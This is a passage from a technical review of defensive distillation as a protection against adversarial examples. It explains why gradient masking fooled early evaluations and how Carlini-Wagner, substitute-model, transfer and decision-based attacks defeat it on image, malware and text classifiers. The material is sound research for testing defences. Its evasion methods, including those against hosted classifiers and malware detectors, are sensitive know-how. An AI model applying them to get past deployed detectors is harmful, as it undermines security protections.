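Against undefended networks with two layers of 200 units, the attack disguised between 63% and 69% of the malware that the network had previously caught, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. Distillation lowered this rate to around 40%, and in the best case from 64% to 38.5%. The distilled networks also missed more unaltered malware, and their accuracy fell from 96–98% to 93–95%. The attack's success rate does not include these additional misses, because it counts only malware that the network caught before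 it was altered.

The paper notes that the benefit was much smaller than on images but does not establish why. It doesn't give the temperature, so too low a setting may be part of the reason. A later malware study, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017), compared distillation at T = 2 and T = 10 and found that the attacker's changes had much less effect on the model distilled at T = 10.

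Defensive distillation barely worked on text. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to sort news articles into four categories and Amazon film reviews into good and bad. Their attack uses the gradient to rank words by importance, then goes through them in that order. It deletes adverbs, and elsewhere inserts or substitutes words from a pool of synonyms, common misspellings and words typical of one class. Replacing "team" with "eventing" in an article about a film changed its classification from Entertainment to Sports.

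| | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without distillation | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Attack success rate with distillation, T = 10 to 40 | 97.2–98.1% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Accuracy without distillation | 75.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy with distillation, T = 10 to 40 | 72.8–74.4% | 78.0–82.5% |

The attack had to change slightly more words when the model was distilled. The average rose from 3.5 to between 3.9 and 4.5 for the news articles, and from 14.8 to between 17.3 and 19.3 for the reviews. The most common number of changes was one, with or without distillation.

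Soll and colleagues suggest that the defence failed because their attack uses the gradient only to decide which words to try first. If masking spoils the ranking, the attack still tries the words, but in a worse order. This explanation fits the small increase in the number of changes.

Another possible reason is that the experiment tested a version of the defence with little masking in it. By their description, they trained the teacher as usual and raised the temperature only when computing its soft labels. A second network that matches those labels at the same temperature would end up with logits of about the teacher's size, so its gradients wouldn't vanish when T returned to 1. They also gave the hard labels a weight of 10% in the training loss, which would have enlarged the logits somewhat, but probably not in proportion to T.

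*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that defensive distillation reduced attack success on medical classifiers by 38%, compared with 58% for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Distillation helped less against attacks that take many steps. In *Trans-defense* (2025), which uses defensive distillation as a baseline for a new defence, accuracy on one dataset was 84.75% under the single-step attack FGSM but 87.24% under an attack that repeats FGSM in smaller steps. The repeated attack should normally do more damage, so the higher accuracy suggests that masked gradients or poor settings weakened the attack.

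## White-box attacks adapted to the defence

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner published two white-box attacks that defeat defensive distillation. The first, from July, is a repaired version of JSMA that fooled a distilled digit classifier in 96.4% of attempts. The second, from August, is a new attack on classifiers in general that succeeded on every image they tried against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both are based on an explanation of why the earlier attacks had failed.

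### Why the earlier attacks failed

The L-BFGS attack looks for a small change to the input that lowers the loss for the target class. On a network distilled at T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient was zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser stopped without making progress. They write that the attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, or by replacing the loss with one computed directly from the logits.

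This diagnosis seems to conflict with the results of Ross and Doshi-Velez, who got usable gradients from the same kind of loss without touching the logits. The software may explain the difference, since the same attack could fail in one library and work in another. The loss for target class t is −log pₜ. If a program rounds pₜ to zero before taking the logarithm, the gradient is unusable. If it computes the softmax and the logarithm together, the target's logit keeps its derivative of −1.

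DeepFool is an untargeted attack that seeks a small L2 change to the image. It treats the network as linear around the image, estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, steps towards it, and repeats until the prediction changes. Its distance formula is much the same as that of Croce and Hein's boundary attack, so large logits alone don't affect it. But if the class scores are saturated probabilities, the gradients are zero and give the attack no direction to move in.

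JSMA fails when it uses probabilities because no pair of pixels appears to raise the target's output. Using logits gives it gradients, but it treats changes in all non-target logits as equally important. Suppose the least likely class has a logit of −100. Raising that to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, whereas lowering the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though only the increase in the target's logit matters to the prediction.

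Carlini and Wagner attribute JSMA's failure on the logits of distilled networks to this flaw. But scaling the logits uniformly doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so if the attack really does worse on those logits, distillation must also change them less uniformly.

### The repaired JSMA

The first attack keeps JSMA's greedy search but goes back to probabilities, which it computes after dividing the logits by T:

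F̂(x) = softmax(z(x) / T)

It also ranks pixels differently. Instead of the product −αβ, it uses the difference α − β, and it picks one pixel at a time instead of a pair. The chosen pixel p is the one with the highest value of

2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

where the sum runs over all classes, including the target. Since probabilities always add up to 1, this sum is zero. The rule therefore just picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

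This also explains why Carlini and Wagner lost no accuracy when they stopped searching over pairs of pixels, which by their count cut the computation per step by a factor of 768. With logits, a pair can meet both of JSMA's conditions even when neither pixel does so alone. Because probabilities sum to one, any pixel that raises the target's probability also lowers the combined probability of the other classes, so the best pair is the two best individual pixels.

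Replacing the product with a difference matters even less, and most of the improvement came from dividing by T. For probabilities, β equals −α, so the product is α² and ranks the pairs in the same order as the difference. Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results with the difference, perhaps because squaring a very small number can round it to zero.

The original attack succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts against the nine-layer MNIST network at T = 100. The repaired attack reached the target class in 96.4% of attempts, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures tested, from 1 to 100.

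Against an undefended network, the same attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison, in which the distilled network was easier to fool, isn't entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to succeed against distilled networks. An attacker facing an undefended network would do better with the original JSMA on logits, which had succeeded in about 96% to 97% of attempts on undefended digit classifiers and changed 32 pixels on average in one of those tests. The results are nearly equal when each network is tested with the attack that suits it. This is good evidence that distillation gave little protection against this kind of attack, but not that it did harm.

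The attack needs a value for T, which the deployed model doesn't use. A white-box attacker can get around this with little difficulty, because they can see that the logits are unusually large and try a few divisors.

### An attack on logit differences

The second attack doesn't need T at all. Like the L-BFGS attack, it balances the size of the change against progress towards the target class, but here the constant c multiplies the second term:

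minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f should be zero or below exactly when the network chooses the target class. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on undefended networks. With random target classes on MNIST, the attack succeeded only 44% of the time using a function based on the difference between two probabilities. It always succeeded using the usual cross-entropy loss, but its images were about 25% further from the originals than with a function based on the difference between two logits.

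Carlini and Wagner traced the problem with the cross-entropy objective to the softmax. On a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat near the original image and then suddenly steep. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. If c, the weight on the objective, is large enough to start the search, it is far too large later on, when the objective outweighs the distance term. The flat stretch exists in undistilled networks too, but distillation makes it much flatter.

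They chose the difference between logits:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

If a scanned 7 has logits of 10 for "7", 6 for "1" and 2 for "4", and the target is "1", then f is 10 − 6 = 4. The attack tries to reduce f to zero. The parameter κ controls confidence. At κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, while at κ = 20 it keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their white-box attacks and higher values to make adversarial examples that transfer between models.

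In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary. The smallest c that worked was usually best, so the attack finds it by binary search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w. Carlini and Wagner then rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, and counted a success only if the rounded image still fooled the network.

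It is easy to see why the attack doesn't need to know T. Suppose distillation multiplies every logit by 100. With κ = 0, f also becomes 100 times larger, and the attacker's objective is

‖δ‖₂² + (c / 100) · 100 f(x + δ) = ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

when the search divides c by 100. The binary search makes this adjustment without the attacker knowing that anyone distilled the network. With κ above zero the scale does matter, since a lead of 20 among logits that are 100 times larger is worth only 0.2 on the ordinary scale.

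The other two versions use the L2 attack or its objective as a component:

- **L0:** The attack starts by allowing changes to every pixel. It runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each pixel's change helped, and restores the least useful pixel to its original value for good. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails on the pixels that remain. JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding pixels one pair at a time, and can't undo a bad early choice.
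- **L-infinity:** This distance depends only on the largest change, so an optimiser can go back and forth between two pixels with nearly equal changes. The attack instead penalises every change above a limit τ. It starts with τ = 1 and lowers the limit by 10% each time all changes fit below it.

Carlini and Wagner retrained the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 architectures with distillation at T = 100. All three versions of their attack succeeded on 100% of the images, whether the target was a random wrong class, the easiest or the hardest. They counted a change of any size as a success, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the networks were fragile. But the changes were only a little larger than those for undefended networks on MNIST, and at most about twice as large on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature didn't increase the L2 size of the changes on MNIST.

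Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, later rebuilt a distilled MNIST classifier and attacked 100 test digits. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times while staying within a maximum distance. They also ran Auto-PGD, a version that sets its own step size, with two different losses:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
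| PGD on cross-entropy | 95% |
| PGD using the logits | 1% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 99% |
| Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio | 0% |

A better optimiser made no difference while it worked with saturated probabilities. The loss in the last row comes from Croce and Hein, who pointed out that even Carlini and Wagner's f changes with the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle defeat it. Their ratio removes the scale:

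−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give −0.75, and so do logits of 400, 100 and 0.

Pintor and colleagues give the maximum change as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could resist. If they used 0.5, we could learn little about distillation from the low accuracies, but the high ones would be even clearer evidence that the cross-entropy attacks had malfunctioned.

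### The unexplained failure of FGSM

Carlini and Wagner reported that distillation remained effective against FGSM even after they divided the logits by T, and said they were "unable to explain this phenomenon". The division should repair FGSM too, since the attack fails for lack of a gradient. The evidence for the anomaly is thin, however. They gave no success rates for this test, and the 2016 report they cited, by Papernot and McDaniel, covers ordinary FGSM and doesn't mention dividing the logits.

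If the effect is real, the distance to the adversarial examples doesn't explain it. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack found examples on the distilled MNIST network at average distances below 0.3, the step size in Papernot and McDaniel's test, even for the hardest target class.

One possible reason is that a single step is a poor way to reach a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner describe a targeted form of FGSM, which reached a random target for only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images on their undefended networks, even though they searched for the best step size for each image. It almost never reached the hardest target. Repeating the step raised all of these rates to 100%. An attack that already fails this often could fail nearly always after a modest change to the network.

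Different measures of success might reconcile Carlini and Wagner's result with that of Ross and Doshi-Velez, who found distilled networks as vulnerable as others to the targeted one-step attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy, so any wrong answer counted against the network, whereas Carlini and Wagner required the target class. For example, a step can make the network misclassify a 7 without making it answer 1.

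*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* offers another possible explanation, that distillation reduces gradients only in small neighbourhoods around the training points. In that case, the restored gradient might point in a direction that stops being useful a short distance from the image. This would hurt an attack that takes one large step more than an iterated attack, which recomputes the gradient after each small step. Katzir and Elovici reject this hypothesis and argue that distillation removes the gradient at every correctly classified input, whether or not it is near a training point. Their argument explains why unmodified FGSM fails, but not why it would keep failing once the division has restored the gradient. Neither paper tests FGSM on rescaled logits, so the anomaly remains unexplained.

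### The claim that targeted attacks cannot be stopped

Katzir and Elovici argued from the success of targeted attacks that defensive distillation inherently cannot stop them. They also argued that any defence that did stop them would destroy the network's ability to learn.

The first part relies on the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit, pₜ − 1, which doesn't vanish in a distilled network. That is correct, but targeting doesn't determine whether an attack works. JSMA is targeted and fails, and so did the L-BFGS attack in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Katzir and Elovici treat JSMA as an exception to their general rule, but the reason it fails is a better predictor of which attacks work. An attack fails when it depends on saturated probabilities, and it can work when it gets a usable signal from the logits.

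They also say that distillation typically increases the targeted gradient by several orders of magnitude, but the derivative in their proof barely changes. For the 7 with logits of 10, 6 and 2, the class "1" has a probability of 1.8% without distillation, so the derivative is already −0.98. The gradient with respect to the pixels does grow, because the logits change more with each pixel, but a sign-based attack doesn't use the gradient's size.

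The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks wouldn't help a defender, because a successful targeted attack also counts as an untargeted one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is why attack papers usually report targeted results and defence papers usually report untargeted ones, which is the stronger claim in each case.

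The second part of Katzir and Elovici's argument goes as follows:

1. The order of a network's output classes is arbitrary, so a network can learn any assignment of labels to classes.
2. To learn, it needs a strong gradient whenever its prediction differs from the label.
3. A targeted attacker computes the loss as if the target were the correct label. To the network, this looks like the start of retraining with the labels rearranged.
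4. The attacker therefore gets a strong gradient, and only a network that can't be trained would withhold it.

A defence can leave the gradients intact and still work by moving the decision boundary farther from the images. Training can change the weights without a fixed limit, but an attacker has to keep the altered image close to the original. The attacker can use the gradient to choose a direction and still fail because the boundary is too far away. In a linear classifier, for example, the gap between two logits might shrink by 10 for each unit of distance towards the boundary. That slope is the same for an image 0.1 units from the boundary and for one 10 units away, but only the first is easy to attack.

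Adversarial training does this to a useful extent. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for many trained defences under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, two of which try nine target classes in turn. One adversarially trained MNIST network classifies 99.35% of unaltered digits correctly, and 90.85% when the attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.3. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the list scores 91.10% on unaltered images and 65.87% when the attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255. A stronger attack could still lower these figures. But the networks clearly learned, and they stop many targeted attacks, so the trade-off isn't the absolute one that Katzir and Elovici describe. Katzir and Elovici also suggest looking for ways to impede learning after training, so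 they accept that a finished classifier doesn't need to remain trainable.

### What an informed attacker gains

Papernot and colleagues doubted that knowing about the defence would help an attacker, because they considered existing attacks approximately optimal. The repaired JSMA is direct evidence against this. The repair was little more than a division, but it raised the attack's success rate from 0.45% to 96.4% on the same architecture and at the same temperature. Carlini and Wagner also noted that the original JSMA was never claimed to be optimal.

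Against undefended networks, the L0 and L2 versions of Carlini and Wagner's second attack found adversarial examples with changes 2 to 10 times smaller than those the best earlier attacks needed. Earlier attacks were therefore far from optimal even without a defence, and an attacker could beat distillation just by using a better attack.

Carlini and Wagner advise designers to find out why an attack fails before they credit the defence, and to look for an argument that nobody can adapt the attack. They also recommend testing against a strong L2 attack and checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended model still fool the defended one.

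The same mistake soon turned up in other defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box security without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three causes of such gradients. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarises them, a defence can "shatter" gradients through steps that have no derivative or through numerical instability, randomise them, or make them explode or vanish in a long chain of computations. Defensive distillation fits the first category because of its rounding errors.

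Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of researchers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had undergone such tests, they substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. For example, running Carlini and Wagner's attack on a new defence is not an adaptive test if the new defence works differently from the earlier one.

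Tramèr and colleagues usually built simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They looked for the one or two components that a defence depended on, and stayed close to plain gradient descent with a suitable loss. They also checked that a higher loss meant a more successful attack, since otherwise even a perfect optimiser could fail. Carlini and Wagner had attacked distillation in much the same way, by finding the saturated softmax and then choosing a loss that avoids it.

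Part of this work can be automated. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. They recommend it as a minimum test. Yu and colleagues turned the division by T into a general repair for the cross-entropy loss. Their attack divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. The attacker recalculates both numbers at every step and doesn't need to know the training temperature. On the CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps with this loss lowered accuracy to 65.95%, close to the 65.87% that AutoAttack reached with at least 4,900 steps.

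Simple checks can also reveal that an attack has malfunctioned. Pintor and colleagues propose six, two of which gave a warning for the distilled network. One tests for gradients that are exactly zero. The other removes the limit on the size of the change. An attack should then succeed, since it could replace the image with one from another class, but on the distilled network the attack failed for all ten images they checked. Either check would have cast doubt on the early FGSM results with little extra work.

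Passing such checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating a check for five common signs of useless gradients as sufficient, because a defence can show none of these signs and still appear robust because its gradients are useless. The best choice of loss also depends on the defence. The difference of logits ratio worked far better than cross-entropy on the distilled network, but cross-entropy worked better when Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. The cross-entropy version reduced that defence's accuracy to 3%, while the logit ratio version left it at 68%.

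## Attacks that do not use the defended model's gradients

An attack that uses only a model's predicted classes is unaffected when the model's gradients vanish. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, so such an attack would take the same steps against the rescaled classifier as against the original and end at the same adversarial example. If the attack does worse against a real distilled model, distillation must have changed more than the scale of the logits.

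*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) distinguishes attackers who see the class probabilities from attackers who see only the final decision. With the probabilities, an attacker can estimate a gradient numerically by changing a pixel slightly and recording how the probabilities change. On a distilled model, the probabilities usually round to 1 and 0 both before and after the change, so the estimated gradient is zero. Masking can therefore stop an attacker who relies on the probabilities, but not one who uses only the final decision.

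### Substitute models

The attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* needs only the labels that the defended model gives to images of the attacker's choice. Against a digit classifier, it works like this:

1. Collect a few images, for example ten handwritten copies of each digit.
2. Submit them to the defended model and record the digit it names for each.
3. Train another network, the substitute, on these images and labels.
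4. Make a slightly altered copy of every image, add the copies to the collection, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the defended model.

Step 4 keeps the number of queries manageable. If the defended model labels an image x as class y, the new image is

x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

where F_y is the substitute's output for class y and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help to locate the boundary between classes. When the researchers queried the model with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The collection doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

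The attack can work even when the substitute is a poor classifier. The team attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained models for its customers. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST images reached only 81.20% accuracy, but FGSM images made on it with ε = 0.3 fooled the hosted model 84.24% of the time. A substitute that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached only 67.00% accuracy, and images made on it in the same way fooled the hosted model 78.72% of the time. For digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to fool Amazon's 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

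FGSM failed against MNIST classifiers distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100 when its gradients were computed on the distilled models, but it succeeded at all three temperatures when they were computed on a substitute model. An attacker with full access to a model can always train a substitute instead, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker than the best black-box one. If a white-box attack fails where a black-box attack succeeds, the white-box attack must have malfunctioned.

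An undistilled substitute keeps the gradients that FGSM needs, even if it copies the distilled model's decision boundaries closely. The labels it is trained on contain no information about the size of the logits, so training on them doesn't give the substitute the huge logits that mask the gradients. The images FGSM produces on the substitute still work on the distilled model. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici argue that this happens because the distilled model inherits the original network's mistakes and becomes more confident in them, so an image that fools ordinary networks probably fools the distilled one too.

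Adversarial training can resist this attack, at least in the simple form tested. The same team trained MNIST classifiers on FGSM examples. With training examples at ε = 0.15, an attack at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time directly and 38.54% of the time through a substitute, which again suggests masking. With training examples at ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. A stronger attack than FGSM might succeed more often, but distillation failed to stop even FGSM.

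Papernot and McDaniel accepted in 2017 that a substitute could defeat the original method, and attributed this to transferability.

### High-confidence examples from an ordinary network

Adversarial examples often fail to transfer, even between undefended models. Soll and colleagues altered news articles and film reviews to fool an undistilled network, then tried them on other networks that had classified the unaltered texts correctly. The news articles fooled distilled networks 32.3% to 33.7% of the time, compared with 36.9% for a network retrained without distillation. For film reviews, the rates were 19.9% to 25.3% with distillation and 25.0% without. A defender who tested only the distilled networks might credit distillation with stopping two-thirds or more of the attacks, when most of them would have failed without it.

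One reason for such failures is that many attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes. The altered input then lies just across one network's decision boundary, and a second network's boundary may be slightly further away. Carlini and Wagner addressed this by raising κ, the minimum amount by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit on the network used to make the example. With κ = 20, that network assigns the target class a probability at least e²⁰ (about 485 million) times that of any other class.

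Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The transfer rate rose steadily with the attack's confidence parameter, κ, and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation at T = 100, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The attacker can make these images without querying the distilled model or having access to its gradients or probabilities.

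κ measures confidence on the ordinary network, so the distilled network's large logits don't directly affect it. Doubling κ doesn't necessarily double the change to the image, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how much the images changed at the two settings, so the higher κ doesn't mean that the distilled network was twice as robust.

The difference could mean that distillation moved the boundaries further from the images, so that an example needed a larger change to cross them. The white-box attacks give this some support, since they also needed slightly larger L2 changes on the distilled MNIST network. But the boundaries might also be equally close and lie in different places. Two networks trained in the same way probably resemble each other more than either resembles a distilled network, and an example that exploits the shape of one boundary transfers less well to a different one. The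 transfer test can't separate these explanations because it doesn't find the distilled network's own nearest adversarial examples. Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap.

Later tests at T = 100 gave less uniform results. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) made targeted examples on an undefended MNIST network, tested them on a distilled one, and counted a success only if the distilled network chose the target class. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the success rate peaked at 87.4% for a random target and 30.5% for the hardest one. The random-target rate is below the original 100%, perhaps because the two groups counted successes differently. Chen and colleagues didn't report the same test between two undefended networks, so the low rate for the hardest target may have little to do with distillation.

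Their own attack did much better. It adds a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's difference between logits, and β sets the weight of the new penalty. At each step, the attack resets any pixel whose change is no larger than β and shrinks the other changes, so fewer pixels are altered. Its success rate peaked at 98.6% for a random target and 87% for the hardest target. An iterated form of FGSM, which has no setting like κ, transferred less than 2% of the time.

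Raising κ too far lowers the attack's success rate. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a similar attack had a success rate of nearly 98% against a distilled MNIST model, but the rate fell once κ exceeded 50. Chen and colleagues saw a similar decline and explained that the optimiser may not find an image with so large a lead, even on the undefended network.

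### Carrying examples from a low temperature to a high one

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, attacked distilled models through their class probabilities, so they had to deal with masking. In exact arithmetic, probabilities are as useful as logits for Carlini and Wagner's attack, because

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The softmax's denominator is the same for both classes, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from the other. But if a probability has rounded to zero, its logarithm is infinite and the difference is lost. Liu and colleagues avoided this by adding a small constant to every probability. They also added random noise to the image at each step so that the search covered a region instead of a single point. At T = 5, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without noise and more than 85% with the best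 amount of noise. At T = 100, it succeeded 26.6% of the time.

They then tried what they called a bypass attack. Instead of attacking the high-temperature model, they made examples on a model distilled at a lower temperature and submitted them to the high-temperature one. These are the success rates for some of the combinations they tested:

| Temperature of the model used to make the examples | Tested at T = 5 | Tested at T = 20 | Tested at T = 100 |
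|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 66.6% | 55.5% |
| 20 | 46.6% | 55.5% | 46.6% |
| 70 | 37.7% | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 24.4% | 26.6% |

The success rate depends heavily on the temperature of the model used to make the adversarial examples, and only slightly on the temperature of the model they are tested on. A high temperature evidently made adversarial examples harder to construct, but gave little protection against examples made on another model. For instance, the model at T = 100 resisted about three-quarters of the direct attacks, but only about a fifth of the examples made on the model at T = 5.

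The examples made at T = 5 worked somewhat less often at T = 100 (78.8%) than at T = 5 (86.6%), which might reflect a small real benefit. But every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/90, so each probably comes from only 90 attempts. The difference would then be seven attempts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Liu and colleagues concede that the bypass attack isn't strictly black-box, because the attacker needs a low-temperature model. They suggest two ways to get one. A company might offer several versions of a classifier at once, with low temperatures for accuracy and high ones for security. Or it might replace a low-temperature model with a high-temperature one, and an attacker could save adversarial examples for the old model and use them on the new one. Raising the temperature of an existing service therefore may not stop old adversarial examples from working.

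### Searching with predicted classes alone

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses neither a second model nor any probabilities. Most attacks start from the original image and move away from it until the prediction changes. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original. With the scanned 7, an untargeted attack goes as follows:

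1. Generate images of random noise until the model labels one as something other than "7".
2. Move this image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the scanned 7 the same.
3. If the model still doesn't answer "7", move the image slightly closer to the scanned 7.
4. Keep the new image if the model's answer is still wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2.

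A targeted attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, such as a real 1. Both targeted and untargeted attacks then move the image randomly along the boundary while bringing it closer to the scanned 7.

The attack adjusts the size of its steps. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It also shortens its steps towards the original image when too many of those fail, and stops when they are close to zero.

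Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on ordinary and distilled networks, using Carlini and Wagner's code to train the distilled ones. FGSM failed on both distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. They reported the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in an image. Multiplying by that number (784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and taking the square root gives the ordinary L2 distance:

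| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure, ordinary network | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reported figure, distilled network | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| L2 distance, ordinary network | 1.68 | 0.13 |
| L2 distance, distilled network | 1.81 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of L2 distances | 1.08 | 1.5 |

Brendel and colleagues described the distances as fairly similar and concluded that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. This fits MNIST, where the distance grew by only 8%, better than CIFAR-10, where it grew by about half. Still, a distance of 0.20 is tiny for a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, it would change each by about 0.0036, less than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

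If distillation had only rescaled the logits, the attack should have found the same distances on both networks, apart from random variation in the search. The CIFAR-10 result therefore suggests that the decision boundaries moved. But the comparison used only one distilled network per dataset, and two undistilled networks might also differ somewhat.

The distances are also only upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the ordinary MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of about 1.31, compared with 1.68 for the Boundary Attack. Ruling out closer examples would take a certified lower bound, which even a better attack can't provide.

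The main drawback of the Boundary Attack is that it needs many queries. On a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker stops once the change to the image is too small to see, but a company could still make the attack impractical by charging for each query or limiting the number of queries.

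*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack that also uses only predicted classes but needs far fewer queries. The attack finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. It then queries a batch of random points around that point and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class. This direction approximates that of a gradient, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model's own gradients.

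Allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.3, this attack succeeded against a distilled MNIST model 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% of the time with 50,000. With an L2 limit of 3.0, it succeeded 91% of the time with 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Masking had little effect on how many queries it needed.

With the same limit of 0.3, which is generous on MNIST, the attack used 50,000 queries and succeeded only 11.0% of the time against an adversarially trained network. That network's accuracy on the attacked digits was 87.58%. The generous limit alone therefore doesn't explain the earlier rates. An attack that uses only predicted classes can be used to distinguish a more robust model from one that merely hides its gradients.

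*HopSkipJumpAttack* also suggests a possible defence. Such attacks have to query the model near the decision boundary, so a service could answer "unknown" whenever the model's confidence is low. Defensive distillation would weaken this defence, because a network with logits 100 times larger stays highly confident until an image is very close to the boundary. For the same confidence threshold, the "unknown" region would be about 100 times narrower. A defender could widen it by dividing the logits by T, but that would also undo much of the gradient masking.

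### Attacks outside these tests

The image experiments described so far all measure changes to individual pixels. An attacker could also rotate or shift the scanned 7, place a printed patch in a scene, or alter an object before a camera photographs it. None of these experiments tested such an attack on a distilled model.

Gradient masking is unlikely to help against rotation. An attacker could try every angle from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps, which takes 61 queries and no gradients. Rescaling the logits wouldn't change the predicted class for any of them. Distillation could help only if training moved the decision boundaries, and the distances measured for small pixel changes are not evidence of how the model would classify a rotated digit.

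The effect of distillation on patches and altered objects is harder to predict. The attacker needs a design that works from different angles and in different light, and would probably use gradients to find it. Gradient masking could stop someone who computed them carelessly on the distilled model. An attacker could instead design the patch on an ordinary network and rely on it transferring to the distilled model, but the digit experiments don't show how well this would work.

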